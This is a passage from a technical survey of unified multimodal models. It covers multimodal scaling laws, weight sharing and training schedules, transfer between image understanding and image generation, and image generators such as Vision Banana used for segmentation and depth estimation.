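$E_j$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The second and third terms are the loss added by finite model size and finite data, respectively.

For two modalities in equal amounts, they added three terms:

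$$L(N, D_i, D_j) = \frac{L(N, D_i) + L(N, D_j)}{2} - C_{ij} + A_{ij} N^{-\alpha_{ij}} + B_{ij} (D_i + D_j)^{-\beta_{ij}}$$

The first term is the average loss of two separate models, each with $N$ parameters. $C_{ij}$ is a constant benefit from learning the modalities together, which Aghajanyan and colleagues called synergy. The last two terms are the loss added by competition, which shrinks as the model and the data grow.

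In a made-up example, the benefit is 0.10 and the data term is 0.04. The model-size term is 0.12 at 1 billion parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters | Competition | Benefit | Net effect on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.12 + 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 worse |
| 10 billion | 0.06 + 0.04 | 0.10 | None |
| 100 billion | 0.03 + 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 better |

In this example, joint training stops reducing performance at 10 billion parameters. The comparison is demanding because the joint model has to match two models that together have twice as many parameters.

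Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted the law to seven pairs of modalities, using models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. For each pair, they then calculated the model size and amount of data that would let a joint model match the average performance of two single-modality models with the least compute. For speech and text, the law predicted 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. To test this, they trained models of 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters on speech, on text and on both. As predicted, the largest joint model, trained on 50 billion tokens, did better than the average of its two single-modality counterparts.

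This is good evidence that scale can remove interference, but it comes from one pair of modalities, and there was no such test for images. The speech result may not carry over to images, which also benefited less from scale than most other modalities in the single-modality fits.

The training runs also showed signs of competition. In one 2.7-billion-parameter run on speech and text, the model stopped improving on speech for about 15,000 steps, although its average loss kept falling smoothly. Such pauses were rarer in larger models.

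### How the laws of 2026 revise this

The 2023 law treats the benefit of combining modalities as a constant, regardless of how the examples are put together. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) showed that this benefit depends on whether both modalities appear in the same example. In one test, a model receives an image of some digits and a recording of others, and must add one digit from each and give the last digit of the sum. If the image shows a 7 and the recording contains a 5, the answer is 2. Neither input alone gives any information about the answer.

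Only paired examples reduced the loss on this part of the task, and only after the model had about 2,900 of them and had trained on them often enough. Extra unpaired images or recordings helped only with digits that one input was enough to identify. Ma and Narayanan's law has a separate term for information that requires both inputs. They fitted it to runs with less than half of the data paired, then used it to predict the loss for fully paired data. The average error was 3.2 percent, compared with 10.4 percent for an extended version of the 2023 law. Their experiments used small classification tasks and fixed model sizes, so they don't test whether interference is lower in larger models.

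Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, addressed that question more directly. They trained 268 mixture-of-experts models on text, images and audio, with up to 8.3 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens. Their law predicts the loss for each modality separately. Leaving out a correction for repeated data, it is

$$L_m = E_m + \frac{A_m}{\left[N e^{c_m(1-h_m)}\right]^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{B_m}{\left[D_m e^{\sum_k v_{k \to m} h_k}\right]^{\beta_m}}$$

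where $h_m$ is modality $m$'s share of the training tokens. The coefficient $c_m$ describes how much of the model's capacity is lost to other modalities. The coefficient $v_{k \to m}$ describes how far data from modality $k$ makes modality $m$'s own data more or less useful.

All three capacity coefficients were negative. If a modality makes up 10 percent of the training data, the model performs on it as if it had only 66 percent of its parameters for text, 47 percent for images and 19 percent for audio. These percentages don't change with model size, but their effect on the loss does. For text, the increase in loss would be a bit less than half as large in a model ten times larger.

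The data coefficients were −0.56 for the effect of images on text and −0.58 for the effect of text on images. In a mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images cancel out the benefit of about 50 billion text tokens. More text would reduce this interference, but a larger model wouldn't, because the interference belongs to the data term.

Khandelwal and colleagues separated image understanding from image generation and found that text data helped understanding (+0.40) but hurt generation (−0.72). They measured understanding by how well the model predicts the words of a caption, so it's not surprising that training on text helps.

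The new law includes no constant benefit from joint training, because Khandelwal and colleagues argued that a model with unlimited data and capacity for one modality would gain nothing from another. In this law, text and images interfere with each other, and the interference shrinks towards zero but never becomes a benefit. This follows partly from their choice of formula. Their largest test model had 12.6 billion parameters, of which only 3.8 billion were active for each token, so they didn't reach the size at which the benefits of joint training on speech and text had offset the interference in 2023.

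The capacity term seems to be the more important of the two. Removing it raised the law's average error by 38 percent, while removing the data coefficients hardly changed the error. But both terms depend on how the training data is mixed, so each can partly make up for the other's absence.

A mixture of experts didn't automatically separate the modalities. In the largest model in the main set of runs, text, images and audio all used the same experts in nearly the same proportions. Khandelwal and colleagues suspected that this was caused by the part of the loss that encourages the model to use all its experts equally. Developers who want different weights for text and images may therefore have to build in that separation, as Zhu and colleagues did with attributes.

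### Which weights to share

Researchers from Meta and Oxford tested different ways of dividing a model in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026). Their models work like Transfusion but use flow matching for images. The standard version has separate feed-forward layers for text and images, so it uses about 1.5 billion of its 2.3 billion parameters to process each token.

The researchers first varied how difficult the images were. They trained each model on 50 billion tokens of ordinary text and 50 billion image tokens, then compared its text perplexity with that of a model trained only on the text.

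| Images | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| Solid colours | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video frames | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

Learning to generate blank pictures made the model slightly better at text, while learning to generate photographs made it slightly worse. The researchers concluded that modalities help each other until the tasks become complex enough to compete for capacity. They didn't identify how blank pictures help. The effects are small. An increase of 0.075 in perplexity is about half a percent of the roughly 16 measured in their longer runs with the same share of text. Every run used the same random seed.

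They then varied which parts of the transformer were shared by text and images. To make any benefits easier to detect, they paired the modality being measured with the simplest version of the other, either solid colours or "words" made of one repeated letter.

| Separate parts | Change in text perplexity | Change in image loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Feed-forward layers | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
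| Feed-forward layers and attention | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| Feed-forward layers, attention and final normalisation | About 0 | About 0 |

Sharing all weights between text and images hurt both modalities. Separating only the feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own, gave the best results. Separating attention as well removed most of the benefit, but in that version text and image tokens couldn't attend to one another. The result therefore isn't evidence against BAGEL's design, which uses different attention weights for text and image tokens but lets them exchange information.

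The result for the fully shared model is hard to explain by limited capacity alone. Solid colours should take up very little of a 1.5-billion-parameter network because there is almost nothing to learn about them, yet training on them made the model's text predictions worse. A conflict between image and text training seems more likely, and giving the image loss three times the weight of the text loss may have made it worse. The researchers didn't repeat this comparison with photographs, so separating only the feed-forward layers may not be the best choice for realistic data.

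### When to start joint training

Many unified models, including Show-o, start from a trained language model. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tests this approach by varying how much text-only training comes first. Each model trained on 1 trillion tokens in total, starting with between 0 and 800 billion tokens of pure text and then switching to half text and half images. Models that switched later did worse at most image tasks, while the benefit for text levelled off after about 600 billion tokens. But models that switched later also trained on fewer images, which could explain much of the decline. The latest to switch saw 100 billion image tokens, compared with 500 billion for models trained on both from the start.

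In a second experiment, every model received the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training after different amounts of text training. Models with more text training beforehand paid less attention to image tokens, and their image-specific layers produced weaker signals. The researchers called this "vision laziness" because a model already good at predicting text can lower its loss without relying much on the image. Training on text, image understanding and image generation one after another, in any order, also gave worse results on image tasks than training on all three together.

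The researchers then checked their main findings with mixture-of-experts models that had 13.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active for each token. Each model trained on 2 trillion tokens. The late-start model received the same number of images, but only in the last 40 percent of training.

| Model | Text accuracy | Image understanding | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, early start | 52.9 | 41.4 | 0.467 |
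| Experts, late start | 51.8 | 40.7 | 0.471 |
| No experts, early start | 52.0 | 40.5 | 0.459 |
| Experts, early start, more text and less image generation | 54.3 | 43.1 | 0.482 |

The early start improved text and image understanding by about a point each, but the late-start model scored slightly higher on GenEval. This comparison is fairer than the smaller timing experiment, though it still rests on one run per model. The biggest improvement came from changing the mixture to 70 percent text, 25 percent image understanding and 5 percent image generation, which was chosen based on the study's findings about which abilities help one another.

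The comparison between models with and without experts shows little about the effect of separating modalities. The expert models had almost four times as many parameters as the 3.5-billion-parameter model without experts, which could explain their advantage. Only 2 of their 16 active experts were reserved for a modality.

### Capacity or conflict?

The same doubt applies to nearly all the evidence for separate weights, because giving each task its own weights also adds parameters. Zhu and colleagues' separate weights made their model larger, and Meta's separate feed-forward layers increased the parameter count by about half. Neither comparison included a fully shared network of the same total size. Some of the gains from splitting may therefore come from the extra parameters, so the gains set only an upper limit on how much of the interference comes from conflict between tasks.

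Text and image understanding probably compete mainly because the model lacks capacity. Larger models lose less performance when tasks share a model, and the remaining loss can be too small to distinguish from the effects of other differences, as in Alibaba's comparison of text-only and joint versions of Qwen3-Omni. Image generation is more likely to involve a real conflict between tasks. Text data made image generation harder in a way that a larger model wouldn't fix, and sharing all the weights caused harm even when the images were very simple.

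Some interference comes from neither of these causes. Unified-IO 2's depth prompts didn't specify which scale to use, and a larger model or separate weights for depth couldn't have made up for that.

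## Do learning to understand images and learning to generate them help each other?

To describe a hydrant or draw one, a model must connect the word "hydrant" with a particular shape, so learning one task might well help with the other. Some researchers have found that each task helps the other, some that the help goes only one way, and others that each task harms the other.

### The case for mutual gains

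Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Unified Vision-Language Models Necessary*, reported that training on each task improved the other. They wrote a program that draws smartwatch screens with a random time, weather icon and battery level, so they knew the correct answer to every question about a screen. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on 120,000 questions and captions, on 60,000 drawing instructions, or on both. The table gives accuracy on the questions.

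| Images to be understood | Images to be generated | Trained on understanding only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP features | SigLIP features | 76.6 | 98.7 |
| SigLIP features | VQ codes | 76.6 | 85.6 |
| VQ codes | VQ codes | 80.5 | 89.3 |
| VQ codes | SigLIP features | 80.5 | 85.5 |

Generation also improved. With VQ codes for both understanding and generation, the FID fell from 210.9 to 190.2. The gains were largest when the model used the same kind of representation for both tasks. To check this, Zhang and colleagues scrambled the input features with a reversible transformation. The understanding-only model did about as well as before, but the best joint model's score fell from 98.7 to 91.3.

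The joint models trained on 50 percent more examples than the understanding-only models, none of which received extra questions to make up the difference. The scores also vary a lot between runs. The model that combined SigLIP features with VQ codes scored 95.9 with 180,000 questions and captions, 90.6 with 240,000 and 99.3 with 300,000, and all of the variation came from telling the time.

The gains were much smaller on photographs. Zhang and colleagues added 350,000 image-generation examples to the training of LLaVA-1.5, a standard vision-language model. The version that generates VQ codes improved from 64.3 to 66.1 on MMBench and from 33.3 to 36.3 on MMStar, both multiple-choice tests. It gained only 0.1 points on GQA and got slightly worse on MME. They didn't test whether training the model to caption the same pictures would have helped just as much.

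### The case for conflict

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding vs. Generation*, found that fine-tuning BAGEL on only image understanding or only image generation made it worse at the other, and that training it on a mixture of both brought negligible gains. They argued that the tasks compete for capacity because a model can learn to produce plausible images without understanding them. But the losses from single-task training may only reflect forgetting, which joint training would avoid.

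Their remedy makes understanding part of generating images. The model writes a plan, generates an image and checks it against the prompt. It then either stops or writes itself an instruction for correcting the image. Reinforcement learning rewards corrections that bring the image closer to the prompt, and stopping when it already matches.

| Version of BAGEL | Generation (GenEval++) | Judging whether a picture matches its prompt | Questions about pictures |
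|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.371 | 60.6 | 86.5 |
| Trained to plan and draw | 0.593 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| Trained to plan, draw, check and correct | 0.689 | 73.4 | 89.6 |

The middle row counts against the idea that the two tasks must conflict. Training BAGEL to generate much better images left its overall understanding scores slightly higher, although its accuracy on counting questions fell from 79.3 to 76.1. Nearly all the improvement in understanding came with the checking stage, which is itself an understanding task. The improvement also transferred little to other skills. A version trained only on counting prompts got better at judging counts, from 62.7 to 71.3, but its score for judging colours stayed at 60.6.

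### What happens when one kind of data is added

A middle view is that the two tasks mostly coexist. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, the Meta study that varied which weights text and images share, supports this view in one direction. The researchers fixed one kind of training data at 50 billion tokens and added 0 to 200 billion tokens of another.

| Data added | Effect on language | Effect on image understanding | Effect on image generation |
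|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | Better in all four groups of tests | Better |
| Image understanding | Slightly worse | – | Better |
| Image generation | Little change | Little change | – |

Training on text helped the model generate images even without a prompt, so the benefit doesn't come only from reading prompts better. The researchers attributed the slight harm from image-understanding data to its captions, which differ in style from ordinary text.

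The understanding and generation data came from the same collection of about 350 million captioned pictures. Adding understanding data therefore also gave the model more captioned pictures to learn from, which may explain part of the improvement in generation. But adding generation data did the same, and understanding didn't improve, so the extra pictures alone can't explain why only generation improved.

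The pattern was the same with three other ways of representing images: raw pixels, separate encoders for the two tasks, and discrete codes generated one at a time. Before each understanding test, however, the researchers trained the model on another 7 million instruction examples, which may have evened out small differences. Generation also took up four-fifths of the mixed training in the largest run without improving understanding.

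### Hiding a colour from one task

Photographs and captions mix many concepts, so Meta's researchers also made about a million scenes whose contents they could control completely. They used CLEVR, a program that renders simple objects on a plain background. Each scene supplied an image-generation example, captions and questions.

They then removed one concept from one task. For example, a model might be trained to draw yellow objects but never trained on a caption or question that mentions yellow. If it can still name the colour of a yellow triangle, it must have learned the colour from drawing. The researchers compared each model with a control trained without the concept in either task.

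| Hidden concept | Passes from understanding to generation? | Passes from generation to understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | No | No |
| Shape | No | No |
| Spatial relation | Partly | No |
| Size | Partly | No |
| Count | Partly | Slightly |

Each concept had only 100 test items, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance, and the slight transfer for counting is weak evidence. The failure with colours may have occurred simply because a model that had only ever answered with seven colour names learned to choose among those seven, regardless of what it knew about the eighth.

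A second experiment suggests that the model had learned something useful. The researchers trained the models for another 2,000 steps on data that included the missing colour or shape. Models that had already drawn it learned to answer questions about it faster than the control did, and their average accuracy over this period was 13.3 to 27.3 percentage points higher. Having already answered questions about a colour didn't help the model learn to draw it, and for shapes the benefit was small.

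This fits one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, in which they removed the weather from all the captions and most of the questions about watch screens, but not from the image-generation examples. Models trained only on understanding struggled to identify the weather, while models trained on both tasks were almost always right. Yet a simple classifier could read the weather perfectly from the image features of both kinds of model, so the understanding-only models had the information but hadn't learned to connect it with words. With generation training, the small number of remaining weather questions was enough for the models to learn that connection.

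### Three ways to share a network

Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, tested how the design of the network affects transfer. Their models read and generate pixels directly, like SenseNova-U1, so no pretrained image encoder could mask the effects of training. All of them started from the same 1.7-billion-parameter language model, in one of three designs:

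- **Fully shared:** text and all images use the language model's weights.
- **Separate visual branch:** text uses the language model's weights, and all images use a second set that starts untrained.
- **Split by task:** text and images to be understood use the language model's weights, and only images under construction use the second set.

The last two are mixtures of transformers, and BAGEL also splits its weights by task. Joint models trained on as many examples of each task as the single-task models did. In the table, GenEval2 measures whether a picture contains what the prompt describes, and HPSv3 estimates how much people would like the picture.

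| Design | Training | General questions | Reading text and charts | Vision-centred and spatial questions | GenEval2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | One task each | 67.8 | 72.0 | 60.7 | 51.2 | 7.05 |
| Fully shared | Joint | 68.7 | 72.1 | 61.8 | 51.0 | 5.92 |
| Separate visual branch | One task each | 64.2 | 66.8 | 59.5 | 57.6 | 7.72 |
| Separate visual branch | Joint | 61.6 | 62.1 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 7.97 |
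| Split by task | Joint | 69.0 | 72.1 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 7.90 |

In the fully shared design, joint training slightly improved understanding but made the pictures less appealing, although they matched their prompts almost as well. With a separate visual branch, joint training improved generation but worsened understanding, by almost 5 points on reading text and charts. Wu and colleagues suggested that one task dominates whenever both have to use the same weights for images, with the language model's weights favouring understanding and an untrained branch favouring generation.

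The split by task avoided both losses. Wu and colleagues trained no single-task versions of this design, but the other rows are reasonable substitutes. An understanding-only version would never use its second set of weights, so it would be the same network as the fully shared model in the first row. The joint model beat that model in all three groups of questions, though by only 0.1 points on text and charts. The joint model also had extra training data, which required it to reconstruct pictures from partly hidden copies, and this may explain some of its advantage.

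They also looked for transfer inside the networks by freezing the fully shared models and training simple classifiers on the features from each layer. Features from the jointly trained model were better for recognising objects, segmenting scenes and estimating depth, most clearly in the early and middle layers. In the separate-branch design, training on understanding made the features of generated images more similar to those of their captions. So each task contributed something useful to the other, even in designs where performance on one of them got worse.

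### Drawing as practice for a related task

General training data may hide transfer that occurs only between closely related tasks. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the split-by-task model on pairs of tasks that require the same knowledge. Half of each training mix was general data with anything related to the task removed.

The first pair of tasks was solving geometry problems and drawing or editing geometric diagrams. This experiment had a control that the others lacked, a third model that used the same diagrams but described them, or the changes made to them, in words.

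| Training | Geometry3K | PGPS9K | MathVerse | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems only | 59.90 | 72.40 | 60.13 | 71.80 |
| Problems, with the diagrams as text tasks | 63.56 | 73.90 | 59.11 | 73.60 |
| Problems, with the diagrams as drawing tasks | 65.39 | 73.40 | 63.15 | 74.30 |

Drawing practice improved all four scores. On Geometry3K, though, practice at describing the diagrams in text produced two-thirds of that gain, so most of it came from extra geometry data rather than from drawing. The remaining 1.8 points are about 11 of the test's 601 questions. On PGPS9K, the other geometry test, the text tasks helped more than drawing did. The best evidence for drawing comes from MathVerse, a broader test of mathematics with diagrams, where drawing beat the text tasks by 4 points.

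The second pair used SVG, a format that stores a picture as code. One task was to write the code for an icon, and the other was to draw the icon from its code. Joint training raised the score for writing code from 80.6 to 81.7, and the score for drawing from 80.2 to 86.5. The joint model was also better at answering questions about an icon's appearance from the code alone. A typical question is how many teeth surround the opening of a gear, which the code doesn't state directly.

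The third pair concerned 3D space. The drawing tasks included showing a scene after the camera moves and filling in the missing middle frame of a short sequence. Joint training raised the average score on nine tests of spatial understanding from 57.2 to 59.0, with gains on eight of them. It also improved generation, reducing the viewpoint error in edited pictures from 0.406 to 0.377 and bringing the generated middle frames closer to the real ones on all three measures.

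The SVG and 3D experiments had no equivalent of the text-only control. The geometry result suggests that giving the model the same extra data in another form would also have produced some of their gains.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Meta's researchers concluded that learning to generate images does little for understanding them, while Wu and colleagues concluded that the two can help each other. Much of the difference comes from what they measured. Meta's researchers added ordinary captioned pictures and tested general abilities. When Wu and colleagues did much the same with their fully shared model, understanding improved only slightly, by about a point or less. Their clearer gains came from drawing tasks chosen because they rely on the same knowledge as the test.

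The tests with hidden concepts were also stricter, because Meta's researchers removed a concept from one task completely, whereas Wu and colleagues trained their models on both tasks in every domain. A model may learn what a shape looks like by drawing it, but still need some example questions and answers before it can use this knowledge to answer questions. That would explain why Meta's models learned hidden colours faster after drawing them, and why joint training improved the features in Wu and colleagues' models more clearly than the models' answers.

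Learning to generate images made the separate-branch design worse at understanding them, but this did not happen in Meta's models, which separate only the feed-forward layers. Sharing the attention weights may be enough to prevent the damage. The pretrained image encoder that Meta's models usually use can't be the whole explanation, because the version that worked from raw pixels showed no damage either.

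### Do finished models use what they know?

Even if training on one task helps the other, a finished model might not combine the two abilities when a problem requires both. *RealUnify* (Shi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,000 problems. In 600, the model has to work something out, for example by doing a calculation or running a piece of code, before it can draw the right picture. The other 400 are multiple-choice questions that should be easier with a sketch, such as questions about a route through a maze or a picture cut into shuffled pieces.

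Each model attempted the problems directly and then in two steps. For drawing problems, it solved the problem in words and then drew the answer. For questions, it drew a picture and then used it to answer.

| Model | Drawing, direct | Drawing, words first | Questions, direct | Questions, picture first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 32.7 | 47.7 | 39.3 | 35.8 |
| Ovis-U1 | 31.2 | 39.3 | 39.0 | 29.5 |
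| OmniGen2 | 30.3 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 30.8 |
| OneCAT | 37.5 | 39.0 | 31.3 | 29.3 |

All 11 open models drew better when they solved the problem in words first. BAGEL's score for drawing the result of a piece of code rose from 7 to 40, and its score for world knowledge rose from 46 to 74. BAGEL evidently had much of the knowledge it needed but didn't use it when drawing directly. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) similarly found that, on drawing tasks that required reasoning, open models scored near zero unless they reasoned in words first.

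Drawing first, by contrast, lowered the average of all eight models tested this way. A stronger image generator didn't fix this. Shi and colleagues paired Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-Image-1, a leading image generator at the time. When the pair worked in words first, it scored 72.7 on the drawing problems, well above every unified model. But on the questions, the pair scored only 31.8, while Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 54.8. BAGEL did better in examples where it received a correct intermediate picture, so inaccurate sketches seem to be a large part of the problem.

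The result may also depend on how the model uses its sketch. *Reversing the Flow* (2026) argues that generating an intermediate image can improve BAGEL's understanding, and compares three ways to use that image: replacing the original with it, showing the model both, and merging their features. In the same study, reasoning in words lowered BAGEL's average score on visual questions from 62.6 to 57.8. Such reasoning seems to help BAGEL plan the images it generates, but it can interfere when BAGEL only has to examine an existing image.

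*UniG2U-Bench* (2026) was designed to test whether learning to generate makes unified models better or worse at understanding, which *RealUnify* doesn't show. It covers more than 30 models and seven kinds of reasoning, and compares unified models with the understanding-only models they were built on, under matching test conditions. This controls for the strength of the original model, which a comparison between BAGEL and Gemini can't do. But the unified model has usually had other extra training too, so the difference isn't purely the effect of learning to generate.

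### The same question in words and in pictures

Another way to look for shared knowledge is to ask a model for the same answer as text and as an image. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 646 questions for this purpose. In one, a picture shows three ducks and two other birds, and the model has to swap the numbers, either by writing "two ducks and three birds" or by drawing them.

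If a model used the same knowledge to answer in words and in pictures, it would be more likely to answer a question correctly in a picture when it had answered it correctly in words. The table shows the results of testing this on the world-knowledge questions. The last column is the product of the two success rates, which is the share of questions a model would get right in both forms if success in one were unrelated to success in the other.

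| Model | Right in text | Right as an image | Right in both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 88.2 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 51.6 |
| OneCAT | 88.3 | 62.9 | 57.1 | 55.5 |
| Show-o2 | 86.3 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6 | 62.6 | 59.2 | 59.2 |

For BAGEL, the share could have been between 46.7 and 58.5 percent, and it was almost exactly what would be expected by chance. Some of the failed pictures may reflect poor drawing rather than missing knowledge, but the overlap is still surprisingly small for a single model.

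Wang and colleagues give each model a gap score from 0 to 100, where 0 means no gap. BAGEL scored 71.5, OneCAT 54.7 and OmniGen2 89.5. These scores are hard to interpret because a model that does badly in both text and images can still get a high gap score. On the counting questions, OmniGen2 answered 9 percent correctly in text and 4 percent in images, yet its gap score was 91.6.

Their training experiment is easier to interpret. They taught BAGEL, OmniGen2 and Show-o about 100 new or deliberately false facts, such as that a microwave oven is a rice cooker, using either text answers alone or generated images alone. After training on text answers to the false facts, BAGEL scored 0.62 on understanding and OmniGen2 scored 0.56, but the images they generated hardly changed. After training on images, Show-o scored 0.89 on generation, but its text answers changed little. *Can Visual Generation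 Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) describes a related finding called modal aphasia, in which a model that has learned to reproduce an image accurately still can't reliably describe it from memory.

Most of these models are from 2025, but *What Generation Knows*, from October 2026, still describes transfer from generation to understanding as limited.

Transfer from understanding to generation can already be useful. In *Transferability Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*, Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) wanted models to draw the right number of objects. Fine-tuning on new pictures can teach this but may also make a model's images look worse, so they trained the models to answer counting questions instead. This improved the object counts in the generated images, and the same method worked for spatial relations and for text inside images. Transfer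 was consistent in models with a fully shared transformer and a single image encoder, but more loosely connected designs showed little or none.

Show-o also has a fully shared transformer, yet the facts it learned in one form didn't transfer to the other. Transfer may depend as much on the kind of knowledge as on the model's design. In Kang and colleagues' experiments and in Meta's synthetic scenes, counting and spatial relations transferred from understanding to generation, but the names of particular colours, shapes and objects mostly had to be learned separately for each task.

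## Can a generated picture be the answer to any vision task?

Much of what BAGEL and Show-o learned as pictures did not carry over to their text answers. One way around this is for a model to answer with a picture. An image generator receives a photograph and a request, then draws the answer in colours with preset meanings, which a short program converts into masks or distances. Unified-IO generated masks and depth maps as images in 2022. Researchers in 2026 start instead from generators that already draw convincing scenes, so they mainly have to teach the colour conventions.

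### From a prompt to a mask

Suppose a user sends the hydrant photograph to such a model and asks for a segmentation with the hydrant in yellow (255, 255, 0), the man in blue (0, 0, 255) and the pavement in grey (128, 128, 128). The model paints a flat picture with three coloured areas, but the colours aren't exact. A program therefore gives each pixel $p$ the class whose colour $c_k$ is nearest to the pixel's colour $C(p)$:

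$$k(p) = \arg\min_k \lVert C(p) - c_k \rVert$$

A pixel painted (243, 238, 20) is 29 units from yellow, 192 from grey and 413 from blue. Yellow marks the hydrant, so the pixel is assigned to it. The hydrant's mask is the set of all pixels closer to yellow than to the other colors.

Pixels on the boundary between two objects are harder to label correctly. If the generator blends the yellow and blue where the hydrant meets the man, the result is grey, and the program labels a thin strip between them as pavement. *Open Vision Banana* (Jadon, Pariza and colleagues, 2026) presents an open model of this kind and reports such specks of the wrong class along the outlines of objects.

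A prompt can't list a colour for each hydrant if the number of hydrants is unknown, so Google's Vision Banana picks a different colour for each object of the requested category. As with Unified-IO, a program then groups pixels of similar colour and deletes specks. For Vision Banana, a speck is any group smaller than 0.02 percent of the image, or about 210 pixels in a 1,024 by 1,024 picture. The program also deletes thin halos and joins separated parts of the same colour.

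### Turning colours into metres

An ordinary grey depth picture shows which things are nearer, but not how far away they are or how brightness relates to distance. In *Let RGB Be the Language of Vision*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an untuned open image editor to generate such pictures of street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset, and fitted the brightness to the true distances. This put 90.1 percent of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance when they treated brightness as the inverse of distance, but only 41.3 percent when they treated it as distance itself.

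Vision Banana uses a fixed code that a program can reverse. A distance of $d$ metres becomes a number between 0 and 1:

$$u = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{d}{10}\right)^{-2}$$

This number is a position on a path from black to white along seven edges of the colour cube, whose three axes are red, green and blue. The path has 1,785 steps, compared with 255 for a grey scale. To decode a pixel, the program finds the nearest point on the path, reads off $u$ and calculates

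$$d = 10\left((1-u)^{-1/2} - 1\right)$$

A hydrant 5 metres away has a code of 0.556, which converts back to 5 metres. The code uses most of its steps on nearby things:

| Distance | Code | Distance covered by one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.174 | 0.4 cm |
| 5 m | 0.556 | 0.9 cm |
| 20 m | 0.889 | 7.6 cm |
| 100 m | 0.992 | 3.7 m |

Rounding is therefore a minor problem at close range, but errors in the colours the model generates matter more. If one colour channel is 18 of its 255 levels too far along the path, a distance of 5 metres is read as 5.2 and 20 metres as 21.5.

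### Vision Banana

In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) made Vision Banana from Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator. They continued training the generator on its original data, mixed with a very small share of vision examples. The depth examples came entirely from rendered scenes. In-house models labelled web images for the segmentation examples, so some of Vision Banana's skill at segmentation may come from those models rather than from learning to generate images.

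"Zero-shot" here means a model has trained on the task but not on the benchmark's own training data. The first three rows of the table use versions of IoU, and SA-Co/Gold tests whether a model can find every object that matches a phrase.

| Benchmark | Vision Banana | Best zero-shot rival | Best rival trained on the benchmark's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, street scenes | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) | 84.2 (SegMAN-L) |
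| RefCOCOg, described objects | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 83.8 (X-SAM) |
| ReasonSeg, descriptions that need reasoning | 79.3, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.0 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 65.0 (LISA) |
| SA-Co/Gold | 47.5, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.6 (OWLv2) | 61.2 (SAM 3 with Llama 3.2) |

SAM 3, a specialist model that segments whatever a phrase names, scores lower than Vision Banana on Cityscapes but higher on SA-Co/Gold. SAM 3 trained on data matching SA-Co/Gold and scores 54.1 on it even without a second model. SegMAN-L, which trained on Cityscapes, beats Vision Banana on that benchmark by more than 14 points. A specialist is still clearly more accurate for a fixed set of categories with plenty of labelled images.

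The large lead over OWLv2 on SA-Co/Gold comes partly from a second model. Most of the benchmark's phrases name something that isn't in the image, and Gemini determines whether Vision Banana should paint anything. On images that contain the object, Vision Banana scores 56.0 and DINO-X, which is also zero-shot, scores 55.2. The overall score is roughly this figure multiplied by a measure of how well the system detects that an object is absent, which is 0.84 with Gemini and 0.38 for DINO-X. Paired with Gemini, DINO-X would score about 46. Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge that earlier systems would also benefit from adding such a model.

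On depth, Vision Banana placed an average of 92.9 percent of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, against 91.8 percent for the specialist Depth Anything 3. Unlike that specialist, it received no information about the camera. But the average covers only the four datasets for which both models had results:

| Dataset | Vision Banana | Depth Anything 3 |
|---|---|---|
| NYU, indoor | 94.8 | 96.3 |
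| ETH3D, mixed | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| DIODE, indoor | 91.7 | 83.8 |
| KITTI, driving | 91.5 | 95.3 |

Vision Banana rivals the depth specialists but doesn't consistently beat them. Without DIODE, Depth Anything 3 would be ahead of it. On nuScenes, a driving dataset outside the four-dataset average, Vision Banana scored 64.3 percent, compared with 84.0 for another specialist, UniK3D. Its lead on surface normals also depends on DIODE. Its average error is lower than that of the specialist Lotus-2 (18.9 degrees against 19.6), but its error is higher on the other three datasets.

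The tuning did little damage to image generation. People preferred Vision Banana's pictures to Nano Banana Pro's 53.5 percent of the time for generation from a written prompt and 47.8 percent for image editing.

### What generators can do without tuning

Gabeur and colleagues didn't report how well Nano Banana Pro performed before they tuned it. Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, tested it and other generators without tuning on ProbeGen, a collection of 11 existing benchmarks with 500 examples from each. They compared 20 models, including specialists and language models. For segmentation, they asked for the target in pure white and everything else in pure black. They used the same program to decode every generator's pictures.

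| Test | Best untuned generator | Best specialist system |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonSeg | 70.3 (Nano Banana 2) | 62.5 (SAM 3 with Qwen3-VL-32B) |
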